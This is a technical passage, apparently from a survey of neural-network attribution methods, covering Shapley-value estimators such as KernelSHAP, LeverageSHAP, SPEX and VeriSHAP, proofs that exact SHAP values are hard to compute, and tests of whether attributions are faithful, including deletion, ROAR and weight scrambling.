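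KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced together with SHAP, uses the passes more efficiently by turning the problem into a regression. It looks for a constant φ₀ and attributions φ₁, …, φₙ that predict the value of each coalition S as well as possible:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the features in S

The regression minimises the squared errors of these predictions, weighted by the Shapley kernel:

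weight of S = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

Here C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions the same size as S. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the linear model must predict both outputs exactly, which gives the attributions completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of the best fit under these weights are the Shapley values. LIME, an older method, also fits a linear model to the outputs for partly hidden inputs, but its developers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so its results generally differ from Shapley values.

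In the min example, the values are 0 for the empty coalition, 0 for each input alone and 1 for both. The infinite weights require φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The two single-input coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimises φ₁² + φ₂², which gives φ₁ = φ₂ = ½.

A regression on all the coalitions of n features would take 2ⁿ calls to the model, so KernelSHAP samples some of the coalitions. Each sampled coalition helps to estimate all the attributions. To improve the sampling, the standard SHAP software draws each coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other features, and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

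### LeverageSHAP and the error for a given budget

KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights in the regression. With 100 features, it picks coalitions of one feature about 25 times as often as coalitions of 50. This choice is plausible but has no particular justification. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) replaced it with leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. Calculating these scores normally requires the whole table of data, which has almost 2ⁿ rows for n features. They proved that the leverage score of a coalition S is 1 / C(n, |S|). Their method, LeverageSHAP, therefore picks a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

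They tested the estimators on tables of data, using decision-tree models because a fast algorithm can compute exact Shapley values for those. The next table shows the typical error with a budget of 10 model calls per feature, as a percentage of the overall size of the Shapley values. (These are square roots of the median squared errors that Musco and Witter report.)

| Dataset | KernelSHAP, basic | KernelSHAP, standard software | LeverageSHAP |
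|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 20% | 7% | 3% |
| NHANES | 19% | 6% | 5% |
| Communities | 30% | 13% | 10% |

Most of LeverageSHAP's gain over basic KernelSHAP comes from the two improvements that the standard software also uses. Pairing each coalition with its complement by itself cut LeverageSHAP's squared error to about a quarter or less.

LeverageSHAP also guarantees a squared error below ε × γ, relative to the size of the Shapley values, with about n log n calls plus a number proportional to n/ε. The quantity γ measures how badly even the best list of attributions predicts the coalitions' values. It is large when the output depends heavily on interactions between features, and all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as it rose. Other researchers have since proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP.

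For the 1,000-token prompt, 10 calls per feature means 10,000 forward passes, or 1.6 × 10^17 operations. That is a tenth of the computation needed for 100 orderings, but the errors in the table may not apply to language models, whose outputs often depend on combinations of words.

Adaptive estimators use the results so far to decide which coalition to try next. This saves model calls but takes extra computing time. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reduces this overhead by orders of magnitude compared with an earlier adaptive method. In typical cases, the model calls take longer than the overhead once each call takes a tenth of a second. A forward pass in the worked example takes about 0.16 seconds. The method works with up to 1,000 features, but its overhead grows disproportionately with the budget and the number of features. On a few small problems, simpler estimators did better for unclear reasons.

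### DeepSHAP and FastSHAP

DeepSHAP avoids sampling. It finds Shapley values for small pieces of the network, such as a single ReLU, where the calculation is easy. A backward pass like DeepLIFT's then combines these values into attributions for the inputs. With one baseline, this takes about as much computation as LRP, but the results are exact Shapley values only if the network is linear.

The min function shows the error in DeepSHAP, which uses activations only at the baseline and the actual input. In network A, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), the first neuron rises from 0 to 1 between these points because of x1. The second neuron is 0 at both, so it contributes nothing and the attributions are (1, 0). Exact SHAP gives (½, ½) because it also evaluates the network at (1, 0), where the second neuron switches on and cancels the first. DeepSHAP also gives (1, 0) for network B. For this function,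 it therefore matches LRP's basic rule and integrated gradients, but not the exact SHAP values it is meant to approximate.

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) moves most of the cost to a training stage. It trains a second network, the explainer, to estimate Shapley values for any input in one forward pass. The training objective comes from the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, so the explainer can learn without examples of correct Shapley values. On tabular and image data, it produced accurate estimates orders of magnitude faster than methods that start afresh for each input.

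A trained explainer suits a service that explains thousands of predictions from one fixed model. It is less useful for a handful of explanations, or for a model that changes every week, because the explainer must be retrained for each new version. A user also can't tell from a single forward pass whether the estimate is accurate for an unusual input, whereas with KernelSHAP they can get closer to the exact values by drawing more samples.

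### Grouping inputs and reusing computation

The simplest way to reduce the number of passes is to use fewer features. For images, users often group neighboring pixels into patches called superpixels and hide or show each patch as a whole. With 100 superpixels instead of 10,000 pixels, one random ordering takes 100 passes. For text, *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that group tokens into phrases, sentences or paragraphs. If the 1,000-token prompt consists of 50 sentences, 100 orderings take 5,000 passes and 8 × 10^16 operations, a twentieth as many as with single tokens.

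Grouping features loses detail, since a sentence's attribution doesn't show which of its words mattered. Some methods recover part of this detail by scoring sentences first and then dividing only the important ones into smaller parts. The choice of groups can also change the result, since Shapley values depend on how the input is divided into features.

Another way to reduce computation works for most language models. They process text from left to right, so the keys and values for the beginning of a prompt don't depend on what follows, and software can compute them once and reuse them for every prompt with the same beginning. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses this in its method, ShaQ, which measures how much each unclear premise in a question adds to the uncertainty of the answer. The question stays at the start of the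 prompt and only the clarifications after it vary, so each call processes little more than the clarifications. Reuse doesn't help much when the features are spread through the prompt, since masking an early word changes the keys and values of everything after it.

### Exploiting sparse interactions

Attributions for single words can be misleading when words work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give "never" and "fails" positive attributions, although each is negative by itself and only the pair is positive. Scoring every combination isn't practical, because 100 words contain about 75 million sets of five.

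SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter. It describes the model's response to masking with a Fourier transform, which assigns one coefficient F(T) to every set of features T:

v(S) = the sum of F(T) × (−1)^(number of features in both S and T), over all sets T

If most coefficients are close to zero, a designed collection of masks can reveal the large ones without checking every set. Kang and colleagues base the design on error-correcting codes, which are used to recover messages from noisy signals. For a fixed number of important interactions, the number of masks grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from 100 features to 1,000 increases the number of masks by about half.

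The coefficients also give Shapley values directly. The Shapley value of feature i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain i and have an odd number of members. For the min function, the coefficients are ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for x1, −¼ for x2 and ¼ for the pair. Each input's Shapley value is therefore −2 × (−¼) = ½.

SPEX still needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced this about tenfold by using a second regularity. When an interaction between several words was important, smaller interactions between some of those words usually were too. For the largest interactions in film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the sets formed by removing one feature were also among the largest.

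ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on randomly masked versions of the input.
2. Train a collection of small decision trees to predict the model's outputs from the masks. Trees of this kind are good at building large interactions from smaller ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which requires no further calls to the model, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests on reviews and captions.

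Butler and colleagues found that, with the same number of calls, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model that scores features separately. ProxySPEX was about 3 times as fast as SPEX on a small text model and 5 times as fast on a larger image-and-text model. The speedup was smaller than the reduction in calls because training the trees also takes time. It should grow with the size of the model, since each avoided call then saves more time.

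Their smallest budget was 2n log₂ n calls. For 1,000 tokens this is about 20,000 forward passes, or 3.2 × 10^17 operations, a fifth of what 100 orderings require but 10,000 times what LRP requires. Both methods also depend on the presence of the patterns they exploit. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when many interactions matter. The trees in ProxySPEX did worse on an artificial function whose large interactions contained no important smaller ones.

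### Run times on language models

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) measured the average time in seconds to explain a film review:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

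The last two methods are slow because they repeatedly replace or blank out tokens and rerun the model. Integrated gradients took only about ten times as long as a single gradient, but with 100 steps at 0.63 seconds each, it would take about a minute.

Counting passes can underestimate the running time of LRP. In Lee and Millan Arias's test on an image transformer, gradient times input ran about ten times as fast as AttnLRP, although both need only a few passes. *There is More to Attention* (2025) also found AttnLRP among the slowest methods on image transformers, slower than several that rely mainly on attention weights. Part of the delay comes from software replacing the ordinary backward pass with custom rules for each layer. Arras and colleagues instead changed a few operations in the forward pass, without changing their results, so that ordinary gradient times input gives the AttnLRP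 relevances. This made AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

*Tokengeist* (2026) timed ContextCite on conversations in which a language model uses tools. ContextCite removes random groups of passages from the prompt and fits a sparse linear model to the results. With 64 forward passes through Qwen2.5-7B on one A100 GPU, each explanation took 9.5 seconds on one benchmark and 25.5 seconds on another. Tracing the sources back through earlier turns of the conversation raised these times to 23.3 and 70 seconds. At the faster rate, about 0.15 seconds per pass, the 100,000 passes in the worked example would take around four hours. A method that only compares the meanings of passages, using a small separate model, took about 0.05 seconds. Because it never runs the model being explained, it can find related text but not measure that text's effect.

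The same gap in running time appears for internal components. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, the backward method LTP took 129 seconds to score the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of question-answering prompts. Activation patching, which reruns the model for each component, took about an hour and a half. Peak memory was similar for the two methods.

Even backward methods need a lot of computation when a user wants to know how relevance moves between layers. Tan and colleagues trace relevance from each token in a later layer to all the tokens in an earlier one, which normally takes a separate backward pass for every token. To save time, they batch several copies of the prompt and trace a different token in each. For a 1,508-token prompt on Qwen3-0.6B, batches of eight reduced the time from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds but increased memory use from 89 to 649 MB. Batches of sixteen were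 slower than batches of eight and used twice as much memory.

On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, doubling the length from 754 to 1,508 tokens raised the time from 3.0 to 13.3 seconds. This is slightly more than the expected fourfold increase from doubling both the number of passes and their length. Tan and colleagues studied agent tasks with prompts averaging 12,374 tokens. If the time kept growing with the square of the length, a prompt of that size would take about 15 minutes, so they skip tokens with little relevance.

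## Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute for neural networks

The exact SHAP formula sums over every coalition of features, and 100 features have about 10^30 coalitions. Decision trees have fast exact algorithms that avoid listing them all, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no such algorithm exists for neural networks, even for some very small ones.

### NP-hard and #P-hard problems

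Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Going through all 2ⁿ coalitions takes exponential time, because each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a proposed solution is quick to check. An example is whether a, b and c can each be set to true or false so that the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is true. Checking one choice of values is easy, but the number of choices doubles with each added variable. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

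#P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many choices make the formula true. Here the answer is 4 out of 8. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as all of these. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. To satisfy "(a and b) or (c and d)" it is enough to make one of the brackets true, but counting the solutions of long formulas of this kind is #P-hard. Nobody has proved that NP-hard and #P-hard problems have no fast algorithms, but most researchers believe it.

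### A short proof

Completeness is enough to show that computing exact SHAP values is #P-hard. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) prove this in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* for any model f that takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. Suppose each input is 1 with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Interventional and conditional SHAP are then the same.

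1. The SHAP values at an input x add up to f(x) minus the average output.
2. All 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, so the average output is the number of inputs with output 1, divided by 2ⁿ.
3. Therefore, the number of inputs with output 1 is 2ⁿ × (f(x) − the sum of the SHAP values).

For yes-or-no inputs, min(x1, x2) is the logical "and". At (1, 1), each input has a SHAP value of 0.375. The third step gives 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1, which is correct because the function outputs 1 only at (1, 1).

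A small ReLU network can compute any logical formula from three building blocks:

- not a: 1 − a
- a or b or c: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- p and q and r: ReLU(p + q + r − 2)

A ReLU network can compute a formula that joins m "or" clauses with "and", using one neuron for each clause and one more to join them. With a fast algorithm for exact SHAP values in all ReLU networks, we could therefore count the solutions of any such formula quickly by building its network, computing the SHAP values at any input, and applying the third step.

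### SHAP values and average outputs

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing a model's average output. A method for computing either one can be used to compute the other.

Their method relies on the fact that a coalition's Shapley weight depends only on its size. It is therefore enough to know vₖ, the total value of all coalitions of size k, for each k. Choose a positive number z, and draw random inputs in which each feature has its actual value with probability z/(1 + z) and a random value from the data otherwise. The average output over these inputs, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, equals

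v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + vₙzⁿ

Repeating the calculation with n + 1 different values of z gives enough equations to solve for every total. For "and" at (1, 1), the result is (½ + z)² = ¼ + z + z², so the totals are ¼, 1 and 1. To find one feature's SHAP value, the method computes these totals for coalitions of the other features, once with the feature present and once with it missing.

This equivalence shows which models have SHAP values that are easy to compute. The average output of a decision tree is the sum of each leaf's output times the probability of reaching that leaf, so its SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. The same is true of linear regression and sums of trees. Computing SHAP values is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid neurons and for logistic regression, which consists of a single sigmoid neuron.

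The result for logistic regression is surprising because SHAP values for its logit, a weighted sum of the inputs, are easy to compute. They become hard to compute when the user explains the probability instead. With very large weights, the sigmoid is almost a step, and the average output is close to the share of inputs whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Comparing this share at two nearby thresholds gives the number of subsets of the weights that add up to a particular total, and counting those subsets is #P-hard. Explaining the logit avoids this problem for logistic regression, but not for a network with hidden layers, whose logit isn't a weighted sum of the inputs.

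The equivalence between computing SHAP values and computing the model's average output fails when features are dependent. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP is #P-hard when the distribution is a table of data, even if the model just returns one of its inputs. One pass through the table gives the average output, but conditional SHAP also needs the average over the matching rows for every coalition. If the common assumptions about #P hold, there is no fast exact algorithm for conditional SHAP on decision trees. TreeSHAP's developers had described such an algorithm, but it was incorrect.

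### Which combinations are easy

Marzouk and colleagues proved that interventional and baseline SHAP take polynomial time to compute for trees and linear regression, even if the features follow a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model generates values one after another from a changing hidden state, so it can represent many kinds of dependence. It includes tables of data as a special case. In the following table, "easy" means polynomial time, and "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions. The last column is for features that follow a hidden Markov model.

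| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional, independent features | Conditional, dependent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Decision tree | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that adds up outputs | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that votes on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
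| Recurrent ReLU network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because SHAP values are additive, so if a model sums its trees' outputs, its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values. This doesn't hold for a majority vote, which can encode a logical formula. If m trees each check one clause and another m − 1 trees always vote 0, the ensemble outputs 1 only when all m clauses are true. As with logistic regression, SHAP values can be easy to compute for the total score even when they are hard to compute for the final class.

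Exact SHAP values are hard to compute for neural networks even with baseline SHAP, which doesn't average over data. The counting proof doesn't work here, because the SHAP values add up to f(x) − f(x′), which takes only two forward passes to compute. Marzouk and colleagues instead base their proof on voting games. In a game where three parties have 3, 3 and 1 votes and a motion needs 6 to pass, the small party never affects the result, so its Shapley value is 0. If the motion needs only 4 votes, any two parties can pass it, and each party has a Shapley value of ⅓. With many parties, determining whether a given party can ever affect the result is as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution.

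A very small network can play this game. Each input is 1 if a party supports the motion and 0 at the baseline. If s is the number of votes in favor and q is the number needed, both whole numbers, the network computes

ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q)

This is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons, the same size as network A, but exact SHAP values for networks of this form become hard to compute as the number of inputs grows.

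The difficulty depends on the weights being very large or very precise. If each party has a small whole number of votes, an algorithm can add the parties one at a time and record how many coalitions of each size reach each total. This is fast because there are few possible totals.

### Width and depth in binarised networks

The same idea extends to larger networks with simple enough weights. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarised networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Each neuron switches on when enough of its inputs match the signs of its weights. An algorithm can therefore read the inputs one by one and keep a running count of matches for each neuron in the first layer.

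What matters is how many combinations of counts are possible. If each neuron can need up to R matches and the layer has W neurons, there are about R^W combinations. With R = 100, that is 10,000 for two neurons but 10^20 for ten. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz store this information in a tensor train, a chain of small arrays, and compute the SHAP values from it. They reached three conclusions about binarised networks:

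- **Fixed depth:** SHAP remains hard, even with a single hidden layer. The layer can be wide enough to have a neuron for each clause of a formula.
- **Fixed width:** SHAP takes polynomial time, however deep the network is. The power of n in the running time grows with the width, so this is practical only for very narrow networks.
- **Fixed width and a fixed limit on R:** the power of n no longer grows with either quantity, so even deep networks with many inputs can be manageable.

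They conclude that width is the main bottleneck for this class of networks. This doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, where, as they point out, exact SHAP values are already hard to compute for a single sigmoid neuron. Ordinary weights can take so many values that even one neuron's running total may have exponentially many possible values. Exact SHAP values are also hard to compute for the voting network, even though it is shallow and narrow. Their result suggests that limiting the precision of weights could make some networks easier to explain exactly, but most useful networks are far too wide for this algorithm.

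### Bounding SHAP values with VeriSHAP

Hardness results concern the worst networks in a class, and a trained network may be easier. VeriSHAP, which Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verified SHAP*, takes advantage of this. It borrows from neural network verification, which proves statements about a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. VeriSHAP works as follows:

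1. Put all the coalitions in one group.
2. Let every undecided feature take any value between its baseline and its actual value, and compute a lower and an upper bound on the network's output over the group.
3. Combine the bounds from all groups into a lower and an upper bound on each SHAP value.
4. Choose the groups that add most to the remaining uncertainty. Split each into coalitions that contain a particular feature and coalitions that don't.
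5. Repeat from step 2 until the bounds are close enough.

When the two bounds for a group are equal, the group needs no more splitting. For example, if the function is the minimum of 20 positive features and the baseline is zero, the output is 0 whenever x1 is missing, which settles half of the 1,048,576 coalitions. Among the rest, the output is 0 whenever x2 is missing. Repeating this split for each remaining feature covers every coalition with 21 groups.

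Each group also needs a total Shapley weight. Suppose the coalitions in a group all contain r particular features and lack s − r others. For a feature i that isn't one of these, their total weight is

1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)]

This is the probability that, in a random order, the r features come before i and the s − r features come after it. The formula avoids adding up the weights of individual coalitions.

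The method's running time depends on how tight the bounds are. In network A, ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 − x2), if x2 is missing and x1 can be anything from 0 to 1, both neurons lie between 0 and 1. Simple interval arithmetic therefore bounds their difference between −1 and 1. Linear bound propagation, which Boetius and colleagues use in their experiments, tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Both neurons equal x1 here, so it bounds the output at exactly 0.

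The experiments compared VeriSHAP with the standard software for enumerating all coalitions, using small networks trained on tabular data and a GPU with 48 GB of memory. The times are medians for ten inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means that the true SHAP value differs from the midpoint of the bounds by at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Coalitions | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
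|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 2^16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German | 2^20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 2^22 | Out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Default | 2^23 | Out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 2^25 | Out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 2^27 | Out of memory | 37 s | Not reached |
| BreastCancer | 2^30 | Out of memory | 49 s | Not reached |
| Annealing | 2^38 | Out of memory | 269 s | Not reached |
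| Sonar | 2^60 | Out of memory | 13 s | Not reached |

Enumerating every coalition was faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features (2^20 coalitions) but infeasible beyond that. VeriSHAP computed exact SHAP values for up to 25 features, only five more than enumeration, and bounds on the values for up to 60.

The bounds of plus or minus 10% are often too wide to show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, since each of Sonar's 60 features would have less than 2% of the output if they shared it equally. In a separate test on one Sonar input, the bounds narrowed to 1.13% within 400 seconds, which is enough to identify features with larger effects.

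VeriSHAP failed to produce tight bounds for three other datasets: HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56) and Online News (58). The HepatitisC and LungCancer networks had only two hidden layers, of eight and four neurons, while the Sonar network had two layers of 32. Neither the number of coalitions nor the size of the network therefore reliably predicts the running time. The width of the first bounds was a much better predictor, so users can often tell early that a case will be slow.

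In one experiment, Boetius and colleagues trained networks with up to 32,768 hidden neurons on the Mushroom data, and running time grew only in proportion to network size. Most of these networks were equally accurate and probably computed similar functions, so the result may not apply to large networks that perform harder tasks.

Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP to explain a network's score for "4" on a handwritten 2 from the MNIST collection. They divided the image into 64 superpixels, which gives 2^64 coalitions, or about 2 × 10^19. VeriSHAP found the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds because the output was constant over many coalitions. The baseline of zeros probably helped, since much of an MNIST image is blank and adding a blank superpixel changes nothing. This case was therefore probably easier than the number of coalitions suggests.

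### What hardness means for estimates

#P-hardness is less of an obstacle for users who can accept estimates. If a model's output always lies between 0 and 1, averaging a feature's effect over about 3,000 random orders gives its SHAP value to within 0.05 with a probability of at least 95%, regardless of the number of features. This is consistent with the hardness proof, which needs extreme precision because it multiplies the sum of the SHAP values for n features by 2ⁿ to get a count. With 100 features, an error of 0.01 in the sum becomes an error of about 10^28 in the count.

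A single run of KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values, took about 3.5 seconds on the Auto data, compared with 316 seconds for VeriSHAP's exact values. However, one run isn't enough to measure the estimate's error, and repeating it 100 times to measure the spread took 351 seconds. Exact values are also useful for testing estimators. Boetius and colleagues used VeriSHAP's values to confirm that LeverageSHAP is more accurate than KernelSHAP on neural networks as well as on tree models.

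Arenas and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can even estimate SHAP values with a guarantee that the error is small relative to the value itself. Their simplest proof adds a new input x to a formula φ to make "φ or x". When x is 1, the output is always 1, so x has a SHAP value of exactly 0 if φ is always true and a positive value otherwise. An estimate with a guaranteed relative error would distinguish these two cases, which is NP-hard for some types of formula.

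They also proved that no fast algorithm can always determine which of two features has the larger SHAP value. Both results hold even for simple formulas without "not", where changing an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output. A ranking based on estimates is therefore reliable only where the gaps between SHAP values are larger than the likely error, which may not be true for values as close as 0.101 and 0.100.

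The difference between a tiny value and zero matters in some audits. Suppose a loan decision model uses a forbidden feature only when 30 other yes-or-no inputs all equal 1, and for a particular applicant all 30 are 0. If the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, the forbidden feature's SHAP value is around 10^-11, and any sample of ordinary size will give an estimate of 0. That estimate is accurate enough for the applicant, but it would mislead an auditor who had to certify that the model never uses the feature. The auditor would need tens of billions of samples to have a good chance of detecting that the model uses it.

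## Tests of whether attributions reflect what the network does

A SHAP value depends on the choice of baseline and value function, so even an exactly computed one may not be faithful to what the network does. Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary trained network. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the inputs, changing the network, or using data whose relevant inputs they know.

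### Deletion and insertion

Many of the comparisons of LRP variants for transformers used deletion and insertion tests. If the attributions are faithful, removing the most relevant inputs first should make the output fall quickly, and adding them first to a blank input should make it rise quickly. Sarpong and Commey describe two shorter versions. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction after removing the top-ranked features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others.

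Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so a good score supports the ranking but not the amounts. Sometimes even the order makes no difference. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), the output falls to 0 whichever input the test removes first, so the attributions (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) get identical scores. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports results for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The attributions failed completeness, but their rankings still passed deletion and insertion tests.

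A bigger problem is that an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color, the accuracy of their classifier, a ResNet-50, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information.

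One response is to include altered inputs in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a set of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. Few existing models have been trained this way.

A language model that writes text may already have learned the answer in training, so removing the passage it relied on changes its output little. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limited the effect of deletion for every method it compared on a set of biographies. In such cases, a small change after deletion is weak evidence that a sentence was irrelevant.

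A language model's own earlier words are also inputs to its later ones. If a model reasons its way to an answer, much of the credit may go to the reasoning, and the scores then reveal little about the prompt's influence. *The Attribution Contract* uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such scores as measures of that influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that passes the credit given to generated words back to the prompt. In deletion-type tests on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat the same attributions without that step in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%.

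### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their experiment into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image with the average color.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy.

An attribution method scores better the more accuracy falls when its top-ranked inputs are removed. The first trial of the test used artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative, and the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only useless inputs were being removed, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

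Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at each ReLU) did no better on photographs than a random ranking of the pixels. Averaging the squared attributions over 15 noisy copies of the image, or taking the variance of the attributions over those copies, did much better. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on the small images of CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or DeepSHAP, highest-ranked first, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone.

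These results are poor, but ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. Suppose x2 is a copy of x1 and a network uses only x1. A perfectly faithful attribution ranks x1 first. When x1 is removed and a new network is trained, that network learns to use x2, so accuracy doesn't fall and the attribution fails the test. This can happen with images because neighboring pixels are often nearly identical. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different model and that accuracy may not fall until every input in a redundant set is removed. They consider a fall in accuracy more informative than no fall.

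A fall in accuracy after retraining can be misleading. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph at random in two ways. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither method used information from a network, so ROAR gives better scores to maps that remove solid blocks.

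Blurring attribution maps from several methods improved their ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring can't add information about the network. Another smoothing filter improved the score in 74. On ROAD, a variant that removes pixels differently, the counts were 78 and 76. A better ROAR score therefore doesn't by itself show that one method is more faithful than another.

### Scrambling the weights

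In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by changing the network instead of the input. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new attribution maps with the original. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels. It memorised over 95% of the training set but did no better than chance on new images, so its maps should also differ from those of a properly trained network.

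Gradients passed both tests, while guided backpropagation's attributions barely changed when the weights were scrambled. Integrated gradients had mixed results. In its attribution map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute attribution stayed similar. But the signs changed, and the rank correlation of the signed attributions dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

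The outline survives because the method multiplies by the input's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, bright pixels tend to get large attributions whatever the weights are. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's pattern into the map. They also found that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text. People who judge a map by eye are likely to see the outline and miss the change of sign.

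Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (*When Explanations Lie*, 2019) extended the test to LRP. They measured similarity with SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images. For the alpha-beta rule with α = 1, β = 0, and for deep Taylor decomposition, similarity stayed close to 1 even after they scrambled convolutional layers. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 had the same underlying problem. The basic rule and DeepLIFT did respond to the weights.

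The recommended combination of the basic rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule below it only partly solved the problem. On VGG-16, the maps changed, but mostly because whole regions became brighter or darker. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer at the end, it did not solve the problem.

Sixt and colleagues also tested how much these rules' maps depend on the class being explained. The maps for a randomly chosen class were again almost identical to those for the correct class, while maps from other methods had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8.

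### The dispute over the scrambling test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which several of LRP's developers co-wrote, argues that the test is unfair for two reasons.

A method passes the weight randomization test if its attribution maps for the trained network and for a copy with random weights have low similarity. Two maps of random noise have a similarity near zero, so a method can pass just because its maps are noisy. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

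The other concerns what scrambling leaves intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should mark the lake as irrelevant both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled a single layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values, so a faithful explanation should stay similar too.

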